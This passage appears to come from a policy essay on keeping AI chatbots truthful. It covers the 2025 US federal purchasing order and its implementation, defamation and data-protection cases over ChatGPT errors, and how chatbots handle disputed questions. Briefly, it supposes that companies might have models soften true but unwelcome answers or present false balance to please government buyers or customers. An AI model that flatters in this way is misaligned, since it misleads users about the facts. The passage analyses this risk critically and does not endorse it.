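The United States has introduced a narrower rule for federal purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete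 or contradictory. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they don't manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, explained how to apply the order in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can end a contract if the company refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and it doesn't cover models that the public uses outside government.

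OMB's memo sets no accuracy threshold and names no test. Agencies must ask companies for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and may ask for scores on tests of honesty or accuracy. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) reports that other critics doubted that neutrality was possible, or feared that the administration would use the order to control what AI tools tell people.

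Federal agencies have since applied the order in different ways. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed requiring companies to ensure that answers are objective and free of intentional partisan judgements (ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026)). The final version asks only for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and GSA planned to make it mandatory from 19 October. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that critics welcomed the change but pointed out that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which it doesn't define. The Defense Department kept both principles in its guidance that month. Its suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may violate them (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract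 Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

The truth-seeking principle is reasonable as written, but the customer judges whether an answer violates it, and the customer is a government with its own interest in many of the facts. A company that wants to keep a contract may find it easier to soften a true but unwelcome answer than to defend it. The safeguards Evans and colleagues propose, such as several independent bodies and rulings based on published evidence, are mostly missing.

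### Defamation and data protection

Older laws already cover some false statements about people. In 2023 the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a ChatGPT answer to a journalist falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact about a person that reaches someone else and damages the person's reputation. In the United States it also requires some fault by the publisher, and a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. These tests were designed for words that a person chose to publish, but no employee of an AI company normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

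The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections, even if an error hasn't harmed anyone's reputation. In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data-protection regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the information but couldn't correct it. Unlike an encyclopedia, a model has no single entry where an editor can correct the date. Blocking the answer prevents the error but can hide accurate information about the same person.

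Neither law helps with a false claim about a medicine or a country's history, because such a claim harms no identifiable person's reputation and contains no personal data. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2024 that companies that provide language models should have a wider legal duty to make those models truthful. Their concern was "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with errors or omissions that may each do little harm but together damage shared knowledge. Like the standard against negligent falsehoods, this duty wouldn't require proof that a system meant to deceive, but someone would have to decide which answers breach it.

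### When experts disagree

Experts haven't settled some questions, so no one can enforce an answer. Suppose a user asks whether government policy reduced Channel crossings and whether the policy was right. A chatbot can state that recorded crossings fell. The cause is disputed, so the chatbot should report how much weight specialists give to each explanation and why. Whether the policy was right depends partly on values, so people who agree on all the numbers may still disagree.

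Attribution makes a disputed claim easier to check. A reader can't easily verify that a policy caused most of a decline, but she can verify that a named researcher concluded this from particular data. The phrase "some experts say" doesn't tell her who the experts are or how many of them agree.

Facts and values can't always be separated cleanly. "Is this medicine safe?" sounds factual, but the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable. A chatbot can state the known risks and then say that patients weigh them differently.

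The main objection to reporting several views is that it can produce false balance. If 19 out of 20 specialists accept one explanation, an answer that gives each side a paragraph may leave readers thinking that opinion is evenly divided, even if every claim in it is true. Companies have a commercial reason to make this mistake, because treating every question as open offends fewer customers. A neutrality rule could have the same effect if a company feared that a buyer would call a well-supported answer ideological.

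Wikipedia's editors try to avoid false balance by giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A chatbot can do the same and state the proportions where someone has measured them. Those proportions can depend on who counts as an expert, since a survey of climate scientists and a survey of everyone with a science degree could give different results.

Proportions also show only what experts think now. In the early 1980s, most specialists would have wrongly rejected the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A good answer at the time would have said that few specialists accepted the idea, described the evidence behind it, and added that trials of antibiotics could help settle the question.
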